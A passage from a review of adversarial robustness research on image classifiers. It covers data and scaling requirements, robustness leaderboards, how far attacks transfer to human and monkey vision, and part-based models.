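examples to be robust, up to a constant factor. Simple averaging succeeds with about ε²√d. For the same ε, an image with four times as many pixels needs about twice as many examples.

The theorem covers every learning method, but only for two classes of this shape. The team also studied images whose values are all +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data. Linear classifiers cannot round, so they still need more data. The amount of data required therefore depends on the classifier's design as well as the task.

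### Why robustness may need more weights

Christiano guessed that labelling all perturbed images correctly takes a bigger network than labelling most of them. Mądry and colleagues found the same in practice. A very small network could learn to classify MNIST digits, but it gave every image the same label when they trained it against strong attacks. Making their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8% and its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

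Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a theoretical reason in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. A small constant means that an attacker has to move an image a long way to change the output much. For a network with p weights that fits n training examples of d values each, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

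Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

About n weights are usually enough to memorise n labels, but memorising them smoothly takes about nd weights, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. A network with 50,000 weights would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and lowering that bound to 1 would take about 154 million weights.

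The proof assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the network fits them more closely than the randomness allows, as a network does when it memorises. It also assumes that the inputs show the concentration of measure found on high-dimensional spheres, and that no weight is astronomically large. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 366 million and still fails on about a quarter of the test images. It also learned from hundreds of millions of different pictures, which gave it little chance to memorise them, so the law may not apply to it.

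### The CIFAR-10 record from 2017 to 2026

Most of the progress since Mądry and colleagues has come from training on more pictures. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. They also proved that in Schmidt's model the extra examples don't need human labels. In 2020 Sven Gowal and colleagues used these photographs to train a larger network.

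Researchers then replaced the extra photographs with generated pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, which produces them by removing noise step by step. ShengYun Peng and colleagues improved the network's design later that year. All accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

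| Year | Source | Extra training pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | none | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 50 million generated | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 73.7% |

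The success of generated pictures is surprising because the generators learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated pictures, and it reached 71.7%. The generator adds an estimate of how birds and trucks vary. One meaning of "semantic" is modelling how images are produced, so part of this progress relies on something from the semantic side of the argument. However, the generator is used only in training, and the finished classifier computes its label in one pass.

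The highest AutoAttack accuracy, the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the most robust model, belongs to MeanSparse. This method, from June 2024, adds an operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues to suppress small variations in its internal features. But RobustBench also lists an adaptive attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, which lowers the accuracy to 73.10%. The unmodified network has 73.71%, so it led the table in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, RobustBench lists a similar drop for MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the 42.66% of the network it modified.

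Bunzel's July 2026 comparison contains no CIFAR-10 model published after 2024. This could mean that adversarial training is near its limit, or only that few groups want to use so much computing power on small images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust networks were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate. On ImageNet the average drop in accuracy was 8.52 points.

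Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss can be unavoidable in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In their example, one sturdy cue gives the right class 95% of the time, and many weak cues together give it almost always. An attacker can reverse all of the weak cues. A classifier that uses only the sturdy cue has an accuracy of 95% with or without an attack. If a classifier instead has a clean error rate of δ, its robust accuracy is at most

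(0.95 / 0.05) · δ = 19δ

A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%.

CIFAR-10 probably doesn't resemble this example. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 93.68% for that of Bartoldson and colleagues. At least part of the accuracy lost to robustness seems to come from too little data or imperfect training.

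### ImageNet

In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues reached about 38% robust accuracy on ImageNet, at the usual budget of 4/255, with a widened standard network. In 2023, Naman Singh and colleagues reached 57.7% by combining a more modern design with better training. A large vision transformer from Chang Liu and colleagues reached 59.6% the same year.

The next advance came from scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Zeyu Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision transformer with about a billion weights, trained on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To limit the computation, the team trained mostly with weak attacks on reduced images, then more briefly with stronger attacks on full-size ones. Robust accuracy rose by 11.4 points, to about 71%.

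This is good evidence that more data and capacity help, since earlier ImageNet training had used far fewer images. It is weaker evidence that they help without richer semantics, because the web images had no class labels and CLIP's text network was used to turn their captions into training targets. The classifier therefore learned from language as well as from attacked images, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

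### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast how much scale would be enough, which made the case for better training easier to test. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65.

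The team fitted this formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. Image quality, measured by FID, adjusts B and E to B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^η. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16.

The loss from limited network size shrinks as N grows, and the loss from limited data shrinks as D grows, but E′ remains however large both become. Better pictures lower E′. The negative ζ means that adding more pictures helps less when the pictures are poor. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy:

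accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, some of them repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695, or an accuracy of 73.7%. This nearly equals the measured 73.71%, although the formula predicts accuracy under an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives accuracies about one point higher. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would multiply the training compute by 100 and raise the predicted accuracy to only about 78%.

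With unlimited weights and training images, only the E′ term would remain. Accuracy would level off at about 84% with the current best image generator and 90% with a perfect one. The team estimates that human accuracy on the attacked images is also about 90%.

Even with perfect training pictures, the team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Their record network took a little over 10^21. At the speeds they assume, 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^30 operations. With the published constants, the best use of that much computing would be to train a network of about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion pictures.

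### What the forecast rests on

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula by using it, along with two alternatives, to choose sizes for new networks. With the same computing budget as the previous record network, which had 267 million weights, they trained a network with 79 million weights on more pictures. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

The forecast of 10^30 operations goes much further beyond the evidence. The largest runs used to fit the constants took roughly 2.5 × 10^20 operations, about four billion times fewer. The forecast also assumes a generator with an FID of 0, which no generator has achieved, and the line that converts loss into accuracy was fitted to networks with accuracies well below 90%. The curve is nearly flat close to its limit, so a small error in predicted accuracy changes the estimated number of operations enormously.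 With the published constants, using a hundred times less computing would lower the predicted accuracy by less than one point.

The plateau is partly an assumption, since the formula contains a constant that doesn't shrink. One of the alternatives fits a simple power law without such a constant. For 10^25 operations and pictures with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for the formula with the constant and 0.63 for the other alternative, which also has a constant. The same conversion gives accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The three methods give fairly similar divisions of computing between weights and pictures, but the accuracies they predict at this scale differ by up to nine points.

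All the runs used one family of networks, one training recipe and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the forecast applies only to extending that recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that real progress will need more efficient training and better designs. The ImageNet result is another reason for caution, because photographs from the web contain information that no generator trained on 50,000 small images can supply.

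Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached an even gloomier conclusion from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the network's size, the training loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether it included a million generated pictures. They then took the best network in each range of computing cost and fitted

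accuracy = C · (operations)^0.01

Under this law, using a hundred times as much computing multiplies accuracy by only 1.047, which would raise 60% to 62.8%. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10^17 times as much. That figure is very sensitive to the exponent: a value just under 0.015 would also round to 0.01, but would reduce the figure to less than 10^12. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%.

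The two studies differ mainly in their data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so their larger runs often used the extra compute on the same images. They found that accuracy rose faster with compute when they included generated images. When they tried to reproduce a recipe with a published robust accuracy of 63.58%, they got only 59.92%. That gap is larger than the gain their scaling law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so small details of training can evidently matter as much as a large increase in scale.

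Both studies support Yudkowsky's doubt that computing power alone would remove the squiggles, at least with adversarial training. They give less support to the claim that understanding is what's missing, because most of the measured gains came from better data and a better balance between model size and the number of training images.

### Attacks that were absent from training

If adversarial training patches symptoms, as Wei Dai suggests, its protection shouldn't extend far beyond the attacks used in training. A famous MNIST network seemed at first to be a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues trained it against L-infinity attacks limited to 0.3, and it was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest such attack they tried. It also seemed to withstand L2 attacks limited to 4.5, although changes of that size can confuse people.

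In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Lukas Schott and colleagues showed that the L2 result was misleading. Using attacks that don't need gradients, they found that the network was highly vulnerable to L2 attacks and to changes in a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues had already found that the network's first layer had learned to compare pixel values with thresholds. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across a threshold near the middle. Thresholding also hides the gradient from the attacker.

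Schott and colleagues found that an ordinary network resists L-infinity attacks on MNIST nearly as well as the hardened network if every pixel is first rounded to black or white. Rounding requires no concept of a digit, so an MNIST classifier can be quite robust within a perturbation budget without human-like understanding. This counts against the narrowest form of the claim that such understanding is necessary. Rounding doesn't work on photographs, whose pixel values are spread across the whole range. The perturbations that fooled the hardened network also often made little sense to people, which weakens Davis's use of a hardened digit classifier as evidence for Christiano.

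In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, testing them against several kinds of attack. One was ordinary adversarial training with L-infinity attacks. The other limited the attacker by a perceptual distance, which compares how a network's internal layers respond to two images and matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do.

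| Attack | Accuracy after L-infinity training | Accuracy after perceptual training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| L-infinity, budget 8/255 | 49.0% | 30.2% |
| L2, budget 1 | 19.2% | 34.9% |
| Slightly shifting parts of the image | 4.8% | 46.4% |
| Recolouring within a limit | 54.5% | 71.0% |

L-infinity training protected well against limited recolouring, which also changes many pixels by a small amount. It gave almost no protection against small shifts, which can change a pixel's value greatly where a dark edge moves over a light background. These results fit Dai's prediction well, because the protection extended mostly to changes that resemble those in training.

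The perceptual version did much better on the attacks that move or recolour the image, although its training included none of the four kinds listed. Its accuracy against L-infinity attacks was 19 points lower. Training on a broader set of permitted changes can therefore make a network more generally robust, but choosing that set requires some knowledge of what people find similar. Here that knowledge came from another measure of distance, and nobody had to give the classifier explicit concepts.

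Scale also seems to help against attacks that use norms not seen in training. The billion-weight ImageNet network was trained against L-infinity attacks, yet it beat the previous records for L2 and L1 attacks by 14.2 and 12.9 points (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). But norm-bounded attacks have a lot in common, so this result does not show how the network would handle shifted, repainted or partly hidden objects.

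### Features and gradients that people recognise

Adversarial training can also make a network's cues more recognisable to people. Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradient of the loss as a picture in which the brightest pixels were those that most affect the answer. These pictures looked like random speckle for ordinary networks, but followed the edges and main parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. When the researchers attacked the robust networks using large changes to the images, the altered images often looked like the class the network now assigned them.

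Shibani Santurkar and colleagues took this further in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from a rough random image, changed its pixels to raise a robust network's score for a chosen class, and got recognisable animals and objects. Bartoldson and colleagues saw a related effect at the standard budget, where attacks on their best network sometimes added features of birds, deer or dogs that weren't in the original photographs.

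The linear example suggests that this happens because the cues the classifier still uses after training take a large change to reverse. In photographs, these are often outlines and large parts, which people use too. An attacker then has to alter them visibly to change the label.

In these studies the same training produced both the robustness and the human-like cues, so the results fit either position. Roy Ganz and colleagues tested the connection in the other direction in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They trained networks without any attacked images, using a loss that rewarded gradients pointing towards recognisable features of each class. The networks became considerably more robust than ordinary ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that human-like gradients can contribute to robustness, but it doesn't show that robustness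 requires them. The MNIST network with its thresholds is a counterexample to such a requirement, and so, to a lesser degree, is the partly robust CIFAR-10 network whose samples Salvatore and colleagues found unrecognisable.

The recognisable cues can also make training labels doubtful. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, but the training procedure still labels it "horse". The labelling problem Dai raised for heavily altered images can therefore arise even within the usual perturbation budget.

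## Whether people are robust, and why

Both positions assume that people withstand the attacks that fool networks. But if something other than understanding makes people robust, their robustness doesn't support the claim that classifiers need human-like understanding. Experiments suggest that people are much more robust than ordinary networks, but nobody has been able to attack a person as directly as researchers can attack a network.

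### What would count as fooling a person

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply the machine definition of adversarial examples to people. The attacker must be able to take any photograph that a person labels correctly, choose any other class in advance, and make the person report that class by changing the picture within a small budget. In their example for machines, an attack made a standard ImageNet network label a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" with a budget of 0.01 for each pixel value, or about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

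Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of this size could make a person mistake the bananas for a crocodile, because people rely heavily on shape and such a small change can't alter an object's outline much. They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether this is true. To prove them wrong, someone would have to show a person the altered bananas in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, offer the choice of banana or crocodile, and get the answer "crocodile".

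Their definition excludes many pictures that people misread. Some photographs are hard to identify. Visual illusions and ambiguous drawings, such as the one that looks like both a rabbit and a duck, depend on particular arrangements of lines. An attack on a network is more worrying because it works on almost any picture.

Hard pictures do lie very close to pictures that people mislabel. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment with 16 classes in which people labelled 50% to 60% of pictures correctly under pixel noise so heavy that all the tested networks were close to chance. The theorem of Ford and colleagues covers any classifier that gives each picture a fixed label, so it would cover a perfectly consistent person. If such a person mislabels 40% of the noisy versions of a photograph, at least half of those versions lie within 0.25σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the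 noise. That total change to the picture is smaller than the change the noise typically makes to a single pixel value. But these pictures are barely legible, so the theorem isn't evidence against the conjecture about clear photographs.

Human error is also hard to define. If people set the standard for correct labels, an altered picture in which everyone sees a crocodile is arguably a picture of a crocodile, and nobody has made a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues avoid this problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) by comparing hurried people with unhurried ones. They count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original photograph's label, and they keep the changes small enough that people with unlimited time generally still see the original object.

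### Why nobody can run a white-box attack on a person

Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human vision supplies no gradients, varies from one trial to the next, and depends on what the person has just seen. Square Attack needs only a classifier's outputs, not its gradients, but it may have to try thousands of versions of one picture. No participant in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment completed more than 950 trials in total, and anyone who had seen versions of the same picture a thousand times would know what it showed.

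Researchers therefore make adversarial examples for networks and test whether they transfer to people. Transfer tests can badly understate vulnerability. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network, for example, withstood most transferred examples but misclassified more than half of the images when attacked directly. Published robust accuracy is an upper estimate of a network's robustness, and transfer tests give a much looser upper estimate for people.

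### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples that were as likely as possible to transfer to people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, since an example that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They put an artificial retina in front of each network to blur the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so people could see them.

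Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation adds the same amount of noise but rarely changes a network's answer.

Most participants made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls (22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same three group sizes, so it probably uses the same data. In that experiment, the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

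More errors could just mean that the perturbation hid something important, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both available answers were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time. This is better evidence that the perturbations contain something people associate with that class.

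The effect falls far short of making people mistake bananas for a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos note that participants scored only about 75% on unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 50%, and that the classes in each pair were closely related. The experiment shows that adversarial perturbations can sway people when they face a difficult choice between similar things.

### Subtle changes with unlimited time

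Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes smaller, between 2 and 16 brightness steps. In each of three experiments, roughly 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, one version might be altered towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock", when the original photograph showed neither, and participants chose which looked more like a clock.

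People's choices were biased in the direction the networks predicted, by an average of between 5 and 7 percentage points in that experiment and between 3 and 5 points in another, where the team had altered the photograph to look more or less like its own class. Larger perturbations had more effect, and the bias appeared for every class the team tested.

The experiments did not show people mistaking an elephant for a clock, because both available answers were consistent with what the photograph showed. But the results count against the premise that the cues attackers exploit mean nothing to people. Veerabadran and colleagues call the visible object the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate one. People seem to register both but identify the image by the object, while an ordinary network classifies it by the perturbation. If so, people and networks differ partly in how much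 weight they give each signal, as Springer and colleagues' work on faint but meaningful cues also suggested.

Unlimited time may not protect people completely from larger perturbations. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, participants' error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial pictures and 8.9% on the controls. The team accepts that the perturbations may simply have obscured useful details.

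### Guessing what a network sees

Buckner's account of what networks lack drew on *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to predict networks' mistakes. In their first experiment, participants saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and another pattern's label, selected at random, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Further experiments used pictures resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures.

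Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, show why this makes the agreement look stronger than it was. When people chose from 48 labels, agreeing with the network on just two of the 48 pictures was enough to count as above chance. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement:

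| Pictures and choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine alternatives | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
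| Three-dimensional objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

They then ran their own experiments, replacing the random alternative labels for ten of the abstract patterns with ones that fitted the same visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, for instance, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%, even though the network was more than 99% confident in its label for each of these patterns.

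People therefore seem to notice some of the features behind a network's answer, such as colour and curvature, but to need much more than these to identify the object. Guessing an answer from a short list is also very different from being fooled. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the objects.

### Images made against robust networks

The effects are much larger when the attacker uses an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using an ordinary ImageNet network and others trained against L2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 or 10. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

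At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give an answer other than the original class about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the perturbations at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

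The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%. When the team started from pure noise, the rate was 70%, but the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing, so a forced choice can make people seem surer than they are.

These results don't necessarily refute the crocodile conjecture, because the budgets are very different. The pictures had 150,528 values, so changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.9. The budget of 30 is nearly eight times as large and allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value. It is still small in the sense that random noise of the same size barely affects people's answers.

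Gaziv and colleagues describe the effect as a set of "bugs" in human vision. The attack may instead have drawn enough of a new animal into the picture to change its correct label. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which fits this explanation, because a longer look should help if the original animal is still plainly visible. If so, many of the pictures are invalid adversarial images, meaning attacked images that no longer show their original class to people.

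The perturbations also had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed the answers of a separately trained copy of the robust network. This could mean that people are more robust than the network, or only that the perturbations transfer better to a network of the same design. Either way, as Reznik and colleagues caution, such transfer doesn't show that people and networks divide images into the same classes.

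### When the attack changes the picture's label

Invalid images matter for the leaderboards because a benchmark keeps the original label however the attack changes the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how often attacks produce invalid images at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled all of these attacked images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. The vision-language model GPT-4 also labelled them.

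The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Of the invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the labelled class.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. They then added the average number of remaining images that the three people labelled correctly.

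| | All attacked images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

About 28% of the network's failures are on images that arguably no longer deserve their original labels, so a classifier would have to disagree with people to get a perfect score on this benchmark. But removing such images raises the accuracy of both the network and people by about six points. The network remains 17 points behind, so invalid images don't explain why it does worse than people.

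The estimate is rough because it relies on only three raters, all from one research group, who knew the project and the dataset. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that people misread some of them without any attack. Average human accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, which the team describes as 25% lower than on the originals. Accuracy on the originals must therefore have been about 85% if "25%" is a proportion, or 89% if it means percentage points. Around a third of the people's errors would then have occurred without an attack. The rule for validity applies only to the attacked version, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear from the start.

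A more basic limitation is that AutoAttack optimised the images against the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues say, the figures don't represent how people would perform under a direct attack. For the same reason, GPT-4's corresponding score of 85.31% doesn't show that it is more robust than the record network. The comparison is between the network's accuracy under a white-box attack and people's accuracy under a transferred one, so the true gap could be smaller than 17 points. It could also be larger if better viewing conditions or more careful raters would improve the human score.

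### Whether weak eyesight explains human robustness

Psychologists distinguish what someone knows or can do (competence) from what they do under particular conditions (performance). Chaz Firestone has applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, as Veerabadran and colleagues note. The two might behave differently because they receive the picture or have to answer in different ways, which would reveal little about what each has learned.

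Zhou and Firestone question what we can learn from tiny perturbations. People may ignore them because of limits in the eye and early visual system, regardless of the concepts they use to identify objects. In one famous example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon because of a perturbation smaller than one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. People don't need understanding to resist a change they can't see. Networks face a different constraint, since most classifiers must choose one of the listed labels even for a meaningless pattern.

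Weak eyesight can't be the whole explanation, though. Networks that Elsayed and colleagues trained with the artificial retina still labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly. People could see those perturbations, yet could generally name the object when they had enough time. Something later in human vision must have helped them disregard the perturbations. For changes as small as those in the crocodile conjecture, poor sensitivity to faint patterns may explain much more of people's robustness.

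### What more time adds

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations of why a longer look helps. The brain's many feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, may make people more robust, but a brief glimpse gives them little time to act. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may still be highly vulnerable, but to different examples that an attacker can't find using networks without feedback.

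Neither explanation shows that understanding is what protects people. A participant has the same concepts of a cat and a dog in a 63-millisecond glimpse as in a long look, so having the concepts isn't enough. Someone who thinks understanding is necessary can reply that people need time to apply their concepts, but that reply itself relies on the difference between competence and performance. Feedback could also help in simpler ways, such as by combining evidence from different parts of an outline.

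If feedback explains why people are robust, engineers could add it to a classifier without first giving the classifier human concepts. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any network with feedback that runs for a limited time is equivalent to a deeper network without it, since one can copy the repeated steps into successive layers. Feedback therefore gives the brain no ability that an ordinary network lacks in principle, although training might not find the equivalent network.

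Tests on visibly damaged images also suggest that robustness doesn't require human-like vision. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy overall, and two exceeded it. But even the best networks agreed with people on which pictures were hard only about half as well as people agreed with one another. If human-level robustness required human-like processing, networks about as accurate as people should make mistakes more like theirs. The pictures were not adversarial examples, however, and the networks were still clearly worse than people on heavily blurred ones.

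### The sensitivity of monkey neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to a white-box attack on a brain, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They loosely compare this area to a network's last layer before the class scores.

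The team built the attack over six days:

1. Fit a network to predict how each site responds to pictures.
2. Use the network's gradients to find the small change that should affect a site's response most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each.
4. Refit the network to the recorded responses and repeat with new pictures.

The team compared brain sites with network units by dividing each one's change in response by how much its response normally varies across unaltered pictures. The brain sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ImageNet network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true sensitivity of the brain sites can only be higher, because the team attacked them through an imperfect model. As that model improved between the second day and the sixth, the effect at the smallest perturbation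 size grew 2.7-fold.

Each site responds more strongly to some classes of picture than others. On average, an L2 change of about 4 could make a picture from a site's least preferred class excite it as much as pictures from its most preferred class did. With a change of 10, the response rose to 310 electrical pulses per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred class. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like members of that class.

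These measurements do not show that the monkey misidentified anything. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, while recognition presumably depends on many neurons together. A change that strongly excites one site may have little effect on the others, much as Nakkiran's adversarial bugs fooled one network but not ten similar ones. Combining many fragile responses might produce fairly robust recognition. Testing this possible explanation would require attacking a large group of neurons at once and recording what the animal reports seeing.

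The units in adversarially trained networks were at least as stable as the monkey's neurons, but such networks still misclassify many attacked images. Either primates would also do so under a good enough attack, or later processing in the brain adds robustness that the networks lack. Only the second possibility would support the idea that human vision contains a solution the networks are missing.

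### Recognition without language

Monkeys also help separate the meanings of "semantic". They recognise objects without being able to describe them in words, so object recognition in general doesn't require reasoning in language. This doesn't show how well they resist attacks. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. The changes influenced both monkeys and people in the direction the network predicted.

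Those changes were easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show that monkeys withstand subtle attacks as well as people do. It does suggest that monkeys and people share some of the visual cues that attackers can manipulate, and that language doesn't make people immune. A more direct test would give both the same sorting task with the same attacked photographs, using changes large enough to fool ordinary networks. If monkeys did as well as people, language could not explain human robustness. But monkeys might have concepts of objects, so the result would leave open whether robustness depends on that kind of understanding.

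## Classifiers trained or built to see as people do

If people withstand attacks because of the way they see, a classifier that sees more as they do should be harder to fool. Researchers have tested this by giving networks one human-like property at a time, such as recognising parts or responding to pictures as a monkey's brain does. Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of roughly 0% at the usual budgets, so almost any change looks like an improvement over them. A similar network that has had adversarial training is a more demanding comparison.

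### Finding parts before naming the object

According to a psychological theory called recognition-by-components, people divide an object into parts and identify it from those parts and their arrangement. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, attributes much of the robustness of human vision to this kind of inference. Experiments on people don't justify so strong a claim, but the idea is easy to test on a network.

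In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) built a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives every pixel a probability of belonging to each part, such as an animal's head or foot. The second, a tiny network, chooses the class using only this map of parts. One version shrinks the map to a 4 by 4 grid before the second stage. Another reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width.

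The team trained both stages together on attacked images with a budget of 8/255, then tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget. These are the results for the 4-by-4 version on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined parts:

| Adversarially trained classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two stages, trained without part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
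| Two stages, trained with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by almost nine points but did not improve robust accuracy. The two-point gain in robustness came from the two-stage design, which a network can have without being given labels for parts such as the head.

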